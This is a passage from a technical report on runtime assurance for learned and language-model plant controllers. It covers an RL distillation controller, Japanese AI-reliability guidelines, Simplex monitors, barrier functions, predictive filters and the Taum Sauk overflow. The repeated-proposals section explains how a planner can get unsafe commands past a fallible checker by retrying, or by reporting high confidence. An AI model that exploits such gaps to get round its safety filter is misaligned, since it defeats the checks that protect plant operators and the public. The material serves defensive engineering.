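The published accounts do not give the rule-based limits, any automatic stop condition, or the extent of the recoverable set. The one figure they give for the condition of the plant is that the policy keeps the level within 5 percent of its target. The staff would like to reduce that to about 2 percent.

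When the reinforcement-learning controller is switched off, an operator has to adjust the two valves every quarter of an hour. Google's cooling plants can fall back on an older automatic controller, but these valves have none because earlier attempts to automate them failed. The operator needs to be available and in practice, and years of successful automatic control give operators few chances to practise. Occasional shifts under manual control would maintain the skill but use some extra steam.

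The plant can also roll back the controller itself. Staff working on a new version of the policy said they could return to the current one if the new one failed. Neither kind of rollback returns the column to its earlier state or recovers butadiene already spoiled.

### What ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa report

The first continuous run lasted 35 days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022. Control Global reports that no operator took over manually and that the column made no off-specification product. Yokogawa makes a slightly weaker claim, that "basically" no human intervention was required.

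After a maintenance shutdown, the trial continued for about a year. Outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C between winter and summer, and the composition of the feed also changed. Yokogawa reports that operation remained stable throughout and that steam use and the associated carbon dioxide emissions were 40 percent lower than under manual control. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. According to Sakura, by 2026 it had been in service for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, without problems related to the model.

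This record is much longer than the two three-month trials of Google's controller with Trane, but its source is weaker, because ENEOS Materials has an interest in the project's reputation and Yokogawa sells the product. The 2026 article is not independent either, because Yokogawa sponsored it and it reports a talk at Yokogawa's own conference.

The 40 percent is also a reduction relative only to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's steam use, according to a footnote in the 2023 announcement. The companies do not explain how they allowed for differences in weather or production between the two periods, whereas Google's alternate-day trials did allow for such differences. A large saving is still plausible, since one person adjusting two interacting valves every 15 minutes will usually leave some heat unused.

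According to the 2023 announcement, the same control model could remain in use after engineers modified the plant during a routine shutdown. But according to Yokogawa's later account, a new, more stable version of the model started work in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the first run. Both could be true if they refer to different shutdowns. The difference matters because a model that keeps working after the plant changes is a much stronger achievement than one that engineers revise after each change.

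"Without model-related problems" is also a narrow claim. It leaves out sensor faults, lost connections and times when operators switched the AI off as a precaution. Like Google, the companies do not say how many such events occurred.

### What Japan's guidelines ask a plant to demonstrate

*Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), published by Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries, gives a method for assessing machine learning in refineries and chemical plants, including controllers like this one. One of its examples is a butadiene plant with a Yokogawa controller. The council cannot compel plants to use the method. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *プラント保安分野における AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改定について* (2021), the notice that sent the revised guidelines to local authorities, describes itself as advice.

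A plant owner has to show that other equipment and people limit how much depends on a learned component, that its developers followed a suitable process, and that they tested it sufficiently. The council assumes that machine learning cannot reach 100 percent accuracy, so it asks owners to rely on the combination of learned and conventional systems for safety.

How much the owner must demonstrate depends on the harm a wrong output could do and the role people play in checking it. The council combines these factors in a table of AI safety levels, from 0 (ordinary quality control) to 0.2. Where the table gives no level, the owner must carry out a full assessment under the functional-safety standards, which cover systems that protect people from hazardous equipment.

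| Worst likely harm | AI acts directly | Person confirms each decision | AI only informs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, or direct damage of 100 million yen or more | Full assessment | Full assessment | Full assessment |
| Less severe injuries, or damage of 10 million yen or more | Full assessment | Full assessment | 0.2 |
| Scratches, or damage below 10 million yen | Full assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
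| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(A further row relaxes the requirement for scratches that people could easily avoid.)

The table shows why the move from recommendations to direct control matters. Suppose a wrong valve position could cause 5 million yen of damage. The AI's level is 0.1 while it only informs the operator, but once it moves the valve itself, the simple table is no longer enough, even though the software and the possible damage are the same.

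The owner can reduce what is required of the AI by adding protection around it, and the council distinguishes two kinds. An *external safety mechanism* is conventional logic that monitors the AI's output and limits or overwrites it, like the rule-based limits at Yokkaichi. If engineers design it under the functional-safety standards and it runs at all times, it lowers the AI's level by one step, for example from 0.2 to 0.1. An *independent safety-related system*, such as an interlock, keeps the equipment safe whatever the AI does. If such systems would prevent any injury or damage, the owner can take that into account when judging the worst likely harm, and the AI's level may fall to 0.

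The level then determines the detailed requirements for data, model and maintenance. For a controller that optimises operation, the council wants developers to verify the simulator thoroughly and test the policy before it enters service, even though reinforcement learning could in principle continue on the live plant. Developers also have to update the model when equipment or procedures change. An optimiser may become unstable if it pursues its target to the limit, so the council suggests restricting its output range.

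The Liaison Council of Three Ministries also published worked examples. Its *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) includes one from Yokogawa and JSR, which then owned the Yokkaichi business. The developers trained the policy on simulator data, tested it on a year of records from the real equipment, and restricted its output to the equipment's safe operating range. But the system in the example gives recommendations to an operator, who decides how to act on them. The example was published ten months before the first run under direct control, so it does not show how the companies assessed the final arrangement. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry*, Yokogawa's Hiroshi Tanoguchi states that the company referred to the guidelines when verifying the model, but he does not give the results.

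In another of the worked examples, from the oil company ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks, the system acts on the plant directly and must indicate when conditions move outside the range it was trained on. This requirement would be useful at Yokkaichi too. The signal could serve as a stop condition, since it would give operators reason to doubt the controller before anything has gone wrong. Because the signal can be wrong, the developers limited how often the system may treat unfamiliar conditions as familiar.

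The guidelines do not cover hardware failures, conventional software, operating procedures or cybersecurity, any of which can cause a well-trained policy to fail. They are also closely connected to the project, because Keiichiro Kobuchi of Yokogawa and Masataka Masutani of the Yokkaichi business had worked together on the committee that formulated them. Guidance often gains practical knowledge this way, but the project's use of the guidelines is therefore not an independent test of either the guidelines or the project.

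### Why protection has to be independent

A simple calculation shows how much safety depends on the separation between a controller and its protections. Suppose that a column suffers a dangerous upset once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year. An alarm then calls an operator, who fails to correct the problem one time in ten. If the operator fails, an interlock shuts the column down, and it fails one time in a hundred. An accident requires all three events:

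$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0001 \text{ accidents a year}$$

That is one accident in 10,000 years. The multiplication is valid only if no common-cause failure links the three events. If a stuck level sensor causes the upset and the alarm uses the same sensor, the alarm never sounds. If the interlock uses that sensor too, nothing stops the upset.

| Source of the upset | Upsets a year | Alarm response fails | Interlock fails | Accidents a year |
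|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fault that affects neither protection | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| A sensor shared with the alarm | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| A sensor shared with the alarm and the interlock | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

In the last row, the plant has an accident every ten years, the same rate as with no protection. Better software would not help much, because even a perfect policy opens the wrong valve when it receives a false reading.

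Such faults account for most accidents even when they cause a small share of upsets. Suppose that one upset in 20 comes from a sensor that all three share. Those upsets cause 0.005 accidents a year, and the other 19 in 20 add less than 0.0001. The plant's accident rate is then about 50 times higher than first calculated, although the protections work in 95 percent of upsets.

A learned controller can change each number in the calculation. It might cause fewer upsets than a tired operator, or more if it runs the column closer to its limits. Operators may respond less reliably to alarms as they lose practice. If they failed half the time instead of one time in ten, the accident rate in the first row would rise fivefold, to 0.0005 a year. The interlock's figure should stay the same if the interlock shares nothing with the controller. Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials do not report which sensors the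 AI, the alarms and the interlocks share at Yokkaichi.

The upset rate is also hard to establish from experience. By the rule of thumb used for Google's trials, four years without a dangerous upset rule out only rates above about 0.75 a year. Supporting the assumption of one upset in ten years would take about 30 years without one. The IEC's process industry standard instead sets a minimum rate. Designers may not assume that an ordinary control system causes dangerous failures less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years. The same caution applies to a learned controller, so a good record does not justify weaker interlocks.

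Independence can also disappear after a plant enters service, as it did before the Taum Sauk reservoir in Missouri overflowed in 2005. Engineers therefore have to check it again after changes to sensors, wiring or limits, including changes that seem unrelated to the AI.

### Machine learning in the functional-safety standards

The IEC 61511 standard grades safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL), from 1 to 4. A level 1 function that has to act only occasionally may fail between one time in ten and one time in a hundred when needed, and each higher level is ten times stricter. The interlock in the calculation is at the boundary between levels 1 and 2.

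The current edition of IEC 61511 has no category for machine learning. It classifies software by type of programming language, from fixed settings to fully general code. The Liaison Council of Three Ministries places learned components in the most general class, for which engineers have to use the software part of IEC 61508, the broader standard on which IEC 61511 builds. That part assumes that people specify what a program should do and then verify that it does it. A learned policy fits that assumption poorly because nobody wrote the rule that connects a reading to a valve position.

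Given the state of the international discussion in March 2021, the council prohibited learned components from carrying safety functions at level 2 or above. They may carry level 1 functions only if they also conform to IEC 61508. The council also does not count several learned components as backups for one another, and it treats an ensemble as one component. By that reasoning, the ten networks in the Google and Trane trials would have counted as a single layer of protection, however closely they agreed.

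The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have since begun to address AI directly, with TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The Yokkaichi controller falls under the second case. Because TR 5469 is a technical report, it offers methods and considerations, but no requirements that a plant could certify against. ISO and IEC have followed it with work on TS 22440, a technical specification intended to supply such requirements.

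Even without a finished standard for AI, it is fairly clear that a plant owner can let a learned controller operate the process if conventional protection remains adequate under the worst outputs the controller could produce. Using a learned system for the protection itself is much harder to justify.

### Language models as a source of plant settings

Researchers are also testing designs in which a language model proposes plant settings and a separate check, such as the safety gate in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, reviews them. FKDPP, the controller at Yokkaichi, learned a narrow task on a model of one column and can produce only valve positions. A language model has general knowledge from text and can respond to a written description of an unusual situation, but it may also propose a setting that suits a different plant.

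As with alarms and interlocks, the value of the check depends on its independence from the language model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model makes a dangerous proposal one time in 20 and the checker misses one dangerous proposal in 20. If their errors are unrelated, one proposal in 400 is dangerous and gets through. If they make the same mistakes, the checker only adds delay, and one proposal in 20 is dangerous and gets through.

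A second language model is likely to share some errors with the first, especially if both are given the same description of the plant. If that description omits a bypass pipe, neither model can account for it. A simulator works differently, so it can catch a setting that sounds reasonable but would flood the column. It will still pass a bad setting if its own model omits the bypass.

A benchmark measures how often a checker catches bad proposals only under the faults its designers included. If the simulator omits a pipe, the benchmark can't measure the effect of that omission, because the simulator also supplies the benchmark's correct answers. Before such a system moved a real valve, it would need to go through the stages that FKDPP went through at Yokkaichi and have an interlock with its own sensor.

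## Backup controllers and safety filters

A plant owner can let an unproven controller run a process if a trusted one can always take over in time. Control engineers have defined "in time" fairly precisely. The Simplex architecture switches between the two controllers, while related safety filters alter individual commands. Both have mathematical guarantees that depend on how much the sensors can measure.

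### Two controllers and a monitor

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex for factories where people were afraid to change the software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that improved a process in a pilot plant. The line manager would not install the improvement in the factory because the last change to the control code had stopped production and the technician who wrote the code had left.

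Running copies of the software on several computers and taking a majority vote does not solve this problem. If engineers upgrade only a minority of the copies, the old copies outvote the new ones. If they upgrade a majority and the new version has a bug, the vote selects the faulty output.

The Simplex architecture has a main controller, a fallback controller and a monitor. The main controller does the everyday work and may be too complex to verify. The fallback is simpler, and engineers have verified that it keeps the plant safe. In every cycle, the monitor checks whether the fallback could still recover the plant if the main controller's command went ahead. If not, the monitor hands control to the fallback.

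Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, points out that the monitor often can't determine whether a command is good, but that running the command is still safe if the plant stays within the margin the simple controller can handle. Engineers can therefore retrain the main controller without verifying it again, which makes Simplex suitable for learned controllers. Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis that Sha supervised, treats the design as a general way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the abilities of another.

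Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the older laws can handle.

Sha and colleagues also built a demonstration in which a computer balanced an upright pole. They invited the audience to put bugs into the controller while it ran, and they report that the bugs could not degrade its performance. A pole is an easy case in one respect, because a few sensors measure everything that matters about it.

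The 1995 design also included rollback. A new controller first ran in an early form of shadow mode and took over once its output had settled. If the switch failed, the system returned to the old controller.

### Recoverable states

As with any stop condition, the monitor has to act before the plant leaves the recoverable set. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour, which is still in the safe set although no braking can prevent the crash. (Hobbs and colleagues call the safe set the "constraint set" and the recoverable set the "safe set", so readers of this literature need to check which meaning an author has in mind.)

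Let $S$ be the safe set, and let $\phi(t; x)$ be the state that the plant reaches if it starts at $x$ and the fallback controls it for a time $t$. The recoverable set is then

$$R = \{x : \phi(t; x) \in S \text{ for all } t \ge 0\}$$

The recoverable set is defined for a particular fallback, so changing the fallback changes the set even if the plant stays the same. For example, a car with worn brakes has to start braking further from a wall than a car with good brakes.

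The water tank from the start of the report, with invented numbers, shows how to calculate the edge. The tank overflows at 5.00 m. With the valve fully open and nobody drawing water, the level rises by 0.05 m a minute. The fallback closes the valve at a steady speed, taking 4 minutes from fully open. The inflow averages half its starting rate in that time, so the level rises by another 0.10 m.

A valve that is only partly open lets in less water and also closes sooner. If $v$ is the fraction by which it is open, the inflow starts at $0.05v$ and stops after $4v$ minutes, which adds $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.05v \times 4v = 0.10v^2$ metres. For a level $L$, the tank is in the recoverable set if

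$$L + 0.10v^2 \le 5.00$$

The tank is recoverable up to 4.975 m with the valve half open and up to 4.90 m with it fully open. Doubling the valve opening quadruples the margin needed below the 5.00 m overflow level, just as doubling a car's speed quadruples its braking distance. If the valve is fully open and the level is between 4.90 and 5.00 m, the tank is not yet overflowing, but it will overflow whatever the fallback does, unless the town starts to draw water.

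### The latest safe trigger

The monitor gets a reading once a minute, which may differ from the true level by up to 0.10 m in either direction. The trigger has to allow for this error, the time between readings, and the water that arrives while the valve closes.

| Allowance | Size | Remaining level |
|---|---|---|
| Rim of the tank | | 5.00 m |
| Sensor error | 0.10 m | 4.90 m |
| Rise between two readings | 0.05 m | 4.85 m |
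| Water that arrives while the valve closes | 0.10 m | 4.75 m |

The latest safe trigger is therefore a reading of 4.75 m. In the worst case, the sensor shows slightly less than 4.75 m when the true level is almost 4.85 m, so the monitor does nothing. A minute later, the water is at 4.90 m. The monitor then starts to close the valve, and the water stops at the rim.

A trigger at 4.95 m would be below the rim but too late, even with a perfect sensor. The level could rise by 0.05 m before the next reading and by another 0.10 m while the valve closed, reaching 5.10 m if the tank were tall enough. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common technique to allow for the time between readings, in which the designer shrinks the recoverable set by a margin based on the plant's fastest rate of change and the length of a time step.

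Now suppose the sensor's mounting slips and the sensor reads 0.5 m too low. Sensors at Taum Sauk also read low before the reservoir overflowed. When the water reaches the rim, the reading is 4.50 m. Any more water spills over the side, so the level stops rising and the reading never reaches the 4.75 m that triggers the monitor. The valve stays open until somebody notices the flood.

A second sensor that works on a different principle is usually a better use of money than lowering the trigger to 4.35 m. The lower trigger would cover an error of this size, but it would give up 0.40 m of storage every day to guard against a rare fault, and would still fail if the sensor slipped by 0.6 m.

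If the monitor returns control as soon as the reading drops below 4.75 m, the two controllers may keep alternating. Hobbs and colleagues call this "chatter" and warn that it can wear out equipment. In a "latched" design, the fallback keeps control until a person resets it or the plant meets a separate condition, such as a level below 4.50 m.

### Control barrier functions

Simplex leaves the main controller alone until the trigger and then removes it completely. A *control barrier function* limits it gradually. The designer chooses a function $h$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the tank, the natural choice is the distance to the rim, $h = 5 - L$. The filter then lets $h$ shrink by at most a fixed fraction $\gamma$ in each step:

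$$h_{k+1} \ge (1 - \gamma)\,h_k$$

Each step can cover only part of the remaining distance, so the water can get very close to the rim but never reach it. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) gives the continuous-time version, $\dot h + \alpha(h) \ge 0$, where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. This condition also lowers the limit on how fast the water may rise as it gets closer to the rim.

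Let $\gamma$ be 0.2, and suppose that the level is known exactly, nobody draws water, and the inflow can change instantly. Full inflow reduces $h$ by 0.05 m a minute. The rule allows this as long as $0.2h$ is at least 0.05, so $h$ must be at least 0.25 m. The filter therefore starts to cut the inflow when the water level reaches 4.75 m.

| Level | Distance to rim, $h$ | Largest rise allowed in a minute | Largest inflow allowed |
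|---|---|---|---|
| 4.50 m | 0.50 m | 0.10 m | 100% |
| 4.75 m | 0.25 m | 0.05 m | 100% |
| 4.80 m | 0.20 m | 0.04 m | 80% |
| 4.90 m | 0.10 m | 0.02 m | 40% |
| 4.95 m | 0.05 m | 0.01 m | 20% |

If the main controller proposes 30 percent inflow at 4.90 m, the filter passes the command unchanged. If the controller proposes 60 percent, the filter reduces it to 40 percent, the closest value the rule permits. The controller remains in control, and the filter changes its commands only as much as the rule requires.

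This filter and the Simplex monitor both start to act at 4.75 m only by coincidence. The filter would start at 4.50 m with a $\gamma$ of 0.1 and at 4.90 m with a $\gamma$ of 0.5. The calculation also leaves out sensor error. To cover an error of 0.10 m, the filter has to use the highest level consistent with the reading, so it must start to cut the inflow at a reading of 4.65 m.

The assumption that the inflow can change instantly matters more. At 4.80 m, the rule allows a rise of 0.04 m in the next minute. But a real valve that starts closing from fully open raises the level by almost 0.044 m in the first minute, so no available command satisfies the rule. The function $h = 5 - L$ describes the safe set but leaves out the state of the valve. A better choice is $h = 5 - L - 0.10v^2$, which reaches zero at the edge of the recoverable set.

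Finding such a function was easy for a tank with one valve. Hobbs and colleagues call it difficult for complex plants, and existing methods may find only a small part of the true recoverable set. The filter is then safe but restricts the controller more than necessary.

### Predictive filters and shields

A *predictive filter* uses simulation, so engineers don't have to describe the whole recoverable set in advance. In the usual design, it simulates one step of the proposed command followed by the fallback. It accepts the command if the simulated plant stays in the safe set and ends in a condition that engineers already know to be safe, such as a closed valve and a level below the rim.

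Suppose the true level is 4.84 m, the valve is fully open, and the controller commands it to stay open for another minute. The simulated level rises to 4.89 m, and then to 4.99 m while the valve closes, so the filter accepts the command. At 4.87 m the same command would lead to 5.02 m, so the filter rejects it and closes the valve at once, and the water stops at 4.97 m.

A simulation can also use current information, such as how much water the town is drawing. If demand lowers the level by 0.03 m a minute, the filter can let the valve stay fully open until the level reaches about 4.96 m. This makes more of the tank usable, but the extra space depends on the demand estimate. If demand suddenly stops when the level is at 4.96 m, the tank overflows, because the valve takes 4 minutes to close and the level rises another 0.10 m in that time.

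The best-documented system of this type in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16, where the unverified main controller is the pilot. The system continuously predicts the path of a single recovery manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls its wings level and pulls up. It carries out the manoeuvre when that path would otherwise come within a buffer distance of the terrain. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds, and the system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

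The designers of the collision avoidance system ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot had warned that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers therefore tuned it to act at almost the last moment, later than an alert pilot would. The same reasoning applies when an operator can disable a plant's safety filter, but acting late leaves less room for prediction errors.

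A system can use simulation to check the fallback's commands as it runs, instead of relying on an advance proof that the fallback is safe. The fallback may then itself be a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes this method. In one of its case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

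A predictive filter checks only the limits its designers wrote down. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated a car whose planner gave faulty orders, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted zone. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults in 108 runs. The car completed its mission in 44 percent of them, the same as with no protection. A filter that also simulated the rest of the mission raised this to 73 percent. The comparison is a little unfair because the Simplex monitor did not have the mission's rules, but a plant's safety filter would miss an unlisted hazard for the same reason.

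*Shielding* applies the same idea to a finite list of states and actions. For the tank, engineers could divide the level into 50 bands and allow three valve positions. For each of the 150 combinations, they would calculate in advance which next actions always leave a way to avoid an overflow. A shield can also enforce rules that don't involve a distance to a limit, such as never starting a pump while its outlet is shut. Researchers also use shields during training so that a controller can learn by trial and error without breaking the rules.

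The drawback of a shield is the size of its table. Adding four measurements with 50 bands each would raise the tank's 150 combinations to more than 900 million.

### What the guarantees assume

All these methods assume a correct model, a known state, a working fallback and no way around the filter.

A correct model includes the condition of the equipment. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that physical failures change how a plant behaves, so a fallback designed for the healthy plant may no longer work. If deposits slow the tank's valve so that it takes 8 minutes to close, the level rises by 0.20 m during closing instead of 0.10 m. The trigger at 4.75 m is then too late, although the software, sensor and limit are unchanged.

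Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models* that a learned model's errors can build up over a long prediction, and that an optimiser tends to favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A safety filter that uses the same learned model as the controller may therefore miss the errors that the controller exploits.

The assumption of a known state is easy to overlook because proofs often include it from the start. Sha and colleagues, for example, assumed in 1995 that the plant's state was observable. In an example from Or, who runs a company in this field, a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m/s needs 0.95 m to stop, but a hidden pallet leaves only 0.80 m of reliably clear floor. A filter should block the move, but if the robot's map is out of date and shows an empty aisle, the move passes the filter's check. This is what Or calls a silent failure,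 since no software crashes and no alarm sounds.

The F-16 system does not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because a false attitude reading could make it pull the aircraft into the ground. The pilot then flies without protection. This is reasonable when an alert person is normally at the controls, but nobody is there to take over at an unattended water tank.

A correctly designed fallback must also run reliably. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the fallback and the monitor run correctly in every control cycle. If all the controllers share one computer and its operating system crashes, the protection stops. Sha wants the simple controller to run on time and be immune to faults in the complex one, and suggests building it directly into hardware.

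Blocking a command is not always a safe fallback. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, criticise safeguards that only refuse commands from language-model agents. If an agent is driving a car towards an obstacle at high speed, refusing its next command does not stop the car. The filter has to supply a better command, which requires knowing the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can still succeed. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that how well engineers can describe this set still constrains the design of safe switching.

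Finally, the main controller must have no route to the equipment that bypasses the safety system. In the 1995 design, a safety unit handled all the main controller's outside communication. A maintenance connection that can write directly to the valve breaks this rule, even if engineers added it for a good reason. A second automatic system acting on the same plant can also invalidate the safety guarantee, as when protective relays on a power grid respond to one another's actions.

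### Repeated proposals

Simplex was designed for a controller that produces one command at a time, but many newer systems produce several. For example, a planner based on a language model may propose an action, receive a rejection from a checker, and try again.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a preprint from September, show how this weakens a checker. Suppose that it examines each proposal separately and has a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing a bad one. If the planner makes ten bad proposals and the checker's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

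$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{10} \approx 0.40$$

After fifty tries, the chance that at least one unsafe proposal has passed the filter is 92 percent. This can happen without a malicious planner, because the system runs the first proposal that passes.

The size of the effect depends on how the checker's errors are related. If it judges every proposal by the same wrong level reading, all ten tries share that error and the risk stays at 5 percent. If it runs a new simulation with random demand for each proposal, the errors are closer to independent. In the worst case, no two errors occur together, and ten tries give a risk of 50 percent.

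Choosing among many candidates can have a similar effect without any retries. The cooling controller that Google and Trane tested checked each candidate separately and usually ran the best one that passed. The same ten networks evaluated all the candidates from the same readings, so the errors were probably far from independent. Even so, the margin for a single prediction does not by itself give the risk for the command the optimiser selects.

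Wan and colleagues propose certifying a set of actions before the planner chooses. The 5 percent must then refer to the chance that the set contains any bad action. They prove that this chance equals the highest chance of a bad action that any planner can cause in that step, even one that retries without limit or has access to the plant's true state.

In the tank example, suppose the valve is half open and the sensor reads 4.85 m, so the true level could be 4.95 m. Leaving the valve half open for another minute adds 0.025 m, and closing it afterwards adds another 0.025 m, which brings the water to the rim. The certified set therefore contains every opening from 0 to 50 percent, and a proposal of 60 percent falls outside it no matter how often the planner repeats it.

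The set of permitted actions must not depend on unverified claims by the planner. For example, if the checker skipped its calculation whenever a language model reported high confidence, a model that always reported high confidence would never be checked. It is safe, however, to narrow the set to the actions the planner suggests.

Over a whole period of operation, Wan and colleagues bound the chance that the plant breaks its safety limit by

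$$\Gamma + \sum_t \varepsilon_t + \eta$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the chance that the true state ever falls outside the range that the software estimates. Each $\varepsilon_t$ is the chance of an error in calculating the set at step $t$, and $\eta$ is the remaining doubt about the design, including the fallback. If a fixed calculation produces the set, as in the tank, every $\varepsilon_t$ is zero. The planner does not appear in the formula, so engineers can retrain or replace it without repeating the safety argument. A poor planner causes more rejections and more time under the fallback.

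$\Gamma$ is easy to underestimate. Suppose each reading has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong by more than 0.10 m. With 1,440 tank readings a day, the daily chance of at least one such error is about 13 percent. Not every error would cause an overflow, but each one breaks an assumption of the guarantee. The same problem arises across sensors. If 13 measurements each have a 95 percent chance of being within their stated range, and their errors are independent, the chance that all 13 are within range is only 51 percent.

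The preprint is a draft with proofs but no experiments. Its result covers a single filter in front of the equipment, and Wan and colleagues say the calculation would have to be redone for several filters on separate channels. However, the point about repeated tries is simple probability and applies to any system that lets a planner retry against a fallible checker.

### States that sensors can barely tell apart

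Certifying a set solves the problem of repeated proposals, but not that of a slipped sensor. Suppose the sensor reads 4.40 m. If the reading is correct, filling the tank is useful. If the reading is 0.5 m too low, the true level is 4.90 m, and another minute with the valve fully open makes an overflow unavoidable.

Wan and colleagues derive a limit on what any filter can achieve in such a case:

$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

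The *risk* $\alpha$ is the chance that the filter permits a bad action when the dangerous explanation is true. The *lost usefulness* $\beta$ is the chance that it blocks the useful action when the harmless explanation is true. The *distinguishability* $\delta$ measures how differently the sensor signals behave in the two cases. It is 0 if the signals follow the same pattern in both cases, and 1 if they always show which explanation is true.

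Suppose the distinguishability is 0.1, perhaps because the signal from a slipped sensor is slightly noisier. The operator wants the filter to permit filling in 90 percent of harmless cases, so the lost usefulness is 0.1. Because the filter can act only on the signals, its chance of permitting filling can be at most 0.1 lower in the dangerous case than in the harmless one. It therefore permits filling in at least 80 percent of dangerous cases, and the risk is at least 0.8.

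The 0.8 applies only when the sensor has slipped, which may be very rare. When it does slip, the filter offers little protection. Better software cannot lower the 0.8, because the limit holds for every rule that uses the same signals. The limit also applies to rules that test the plant first, for instance by moving the valve slightly and watching the response, if $\delta$ is the distinguishability that the best such test achieves.

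A better sensor raises the distinguishability, which has to reach at least 0.89 to make a risk of 0.01 possible with the same usefulness. A second level sensor on a separate mounting could achieve that, since the two readings would disagree by about half a metre after one sensor slipped. The inequality gives only a minimum, so the filter still has to use the second reading properly to achieve that risk.

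A cautious default makes the filter less useful. With a distinguishability of 0.1, the filter can avoid all risk only if it blocks filling in at least 90 percent of harmless cases, so the tank would often run low. A less disruptive option is an action that is acceptable under both explanations. If a flow meter measures how much water the town draws, the valve can let in the same amount. The level then stays at 4.40 m or 4.90 m, whichever is true, and the town keeps its supply while someone checks the sensor.

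Engineers can also remove the dangerous case when they design the plant. A mechanical float that always shuts the inlet before the water reaches 4.80 m makes a true level of 4.90 m impossible, so the filter no longer has to distinguish the two cases. The tank loses 0.20 m of storage, and its safety then depends on the float.

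## The Taum Sauk reservoir overflow of 2005

In December 2005, the pumps at the Taum Sauk power station in Missouri overfilled a mountaintop reservoir, and its dam collapsed. The plant ran on conventional automation, with no machine learning, but its failure is useful here because official inquiries documented almost every limit and stop condition, and most of the changes staff made to them.

Staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licensed the plant, set out the facts in *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006). FERC also appointed three independent engineers to explain the technical causes, which they did in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006). Lawyers for the plant's owner, AmerenUE, hired two companies. Siemens (2006) examined the control system, and RIZZO's *Operation and Control at Taum Sauk* covers the instruments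 and how AmerenUE managed them.

### A reservoir without an overflow

Taum Sauk stores energy by pumping water uphill at night, when electricity is cheap, and letting it run back down through turbines during the day. Pumping usually started at about 10 p.m. and ended between 5 and 6:30 a.m. Operators at another hydroelectric plant, more than 160 miles away by road, started and stopped the pumps on instructions from St. Louis. Nobody worked at Taum Sauk at night, and the operators had no camera view of the water.

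The upper reservoir was a ring of piled rock topped by a 10-foot concrete wall. No river flowed into it, so its designers left out a spillway, a channel that lets excess water escape safely. They relied instead on automatic controls to stop the pumps.

The dam was also unlikely to survive an overflow. Hendron and colleagues found that its outer slope was steep and its rock contained a lot of sand and finer material, which water washes away easily. They contrast it with the dam at Cabin Creek, a Colorado reservoir that also had no spillway. Pumps overfilled that reservoir too, but its dam, made of cleaner and better compacted rock, held.

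### The protection installed in 2004

AmerenUE lined the leaking reservoir with a plastic sheet in autumn 2004 and replaced the level instruments at the same time. Three pressure transducers, which measure the weight of the water above them, hung near the bottom. The control system averaged their readings and stopped the pumps one after the other, the last at 1,596 feet. (All levels here are in feet above sea level.)

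The emergency stop used two conductivity probes, metal rods that complete an electrical circuit when water touches them. They hung near the top of the reservoir, at 1,596.0 and 1,596.2 feet, and water touching either one stopped both pumps. Because the probes worked on a different principle from the transducers, they could catch an error in the normal level reading. But both sets of instruments sent their signals through the same network of programmable controllers, and Siemens found no hardwired connection that could stop the pumps without that network.

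The emergency probes were also at almost the same level as the normal stop, so small waves in a full reservoir could trip them when nothing was wrong. An emergency stop was much more abrupt than a normal one and strained the tunnel and machinery. AmerenUE widened the gap by raising the probes. According to RIZZO, it should have lowered the normal stop instead.

### A limit that did not follow the wall

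The rock had settled since 1963, and the wall had sunk with it. Its top was originally at 1,599 feet, but by November 2004 its lowest point was at 1,597.0 feet.

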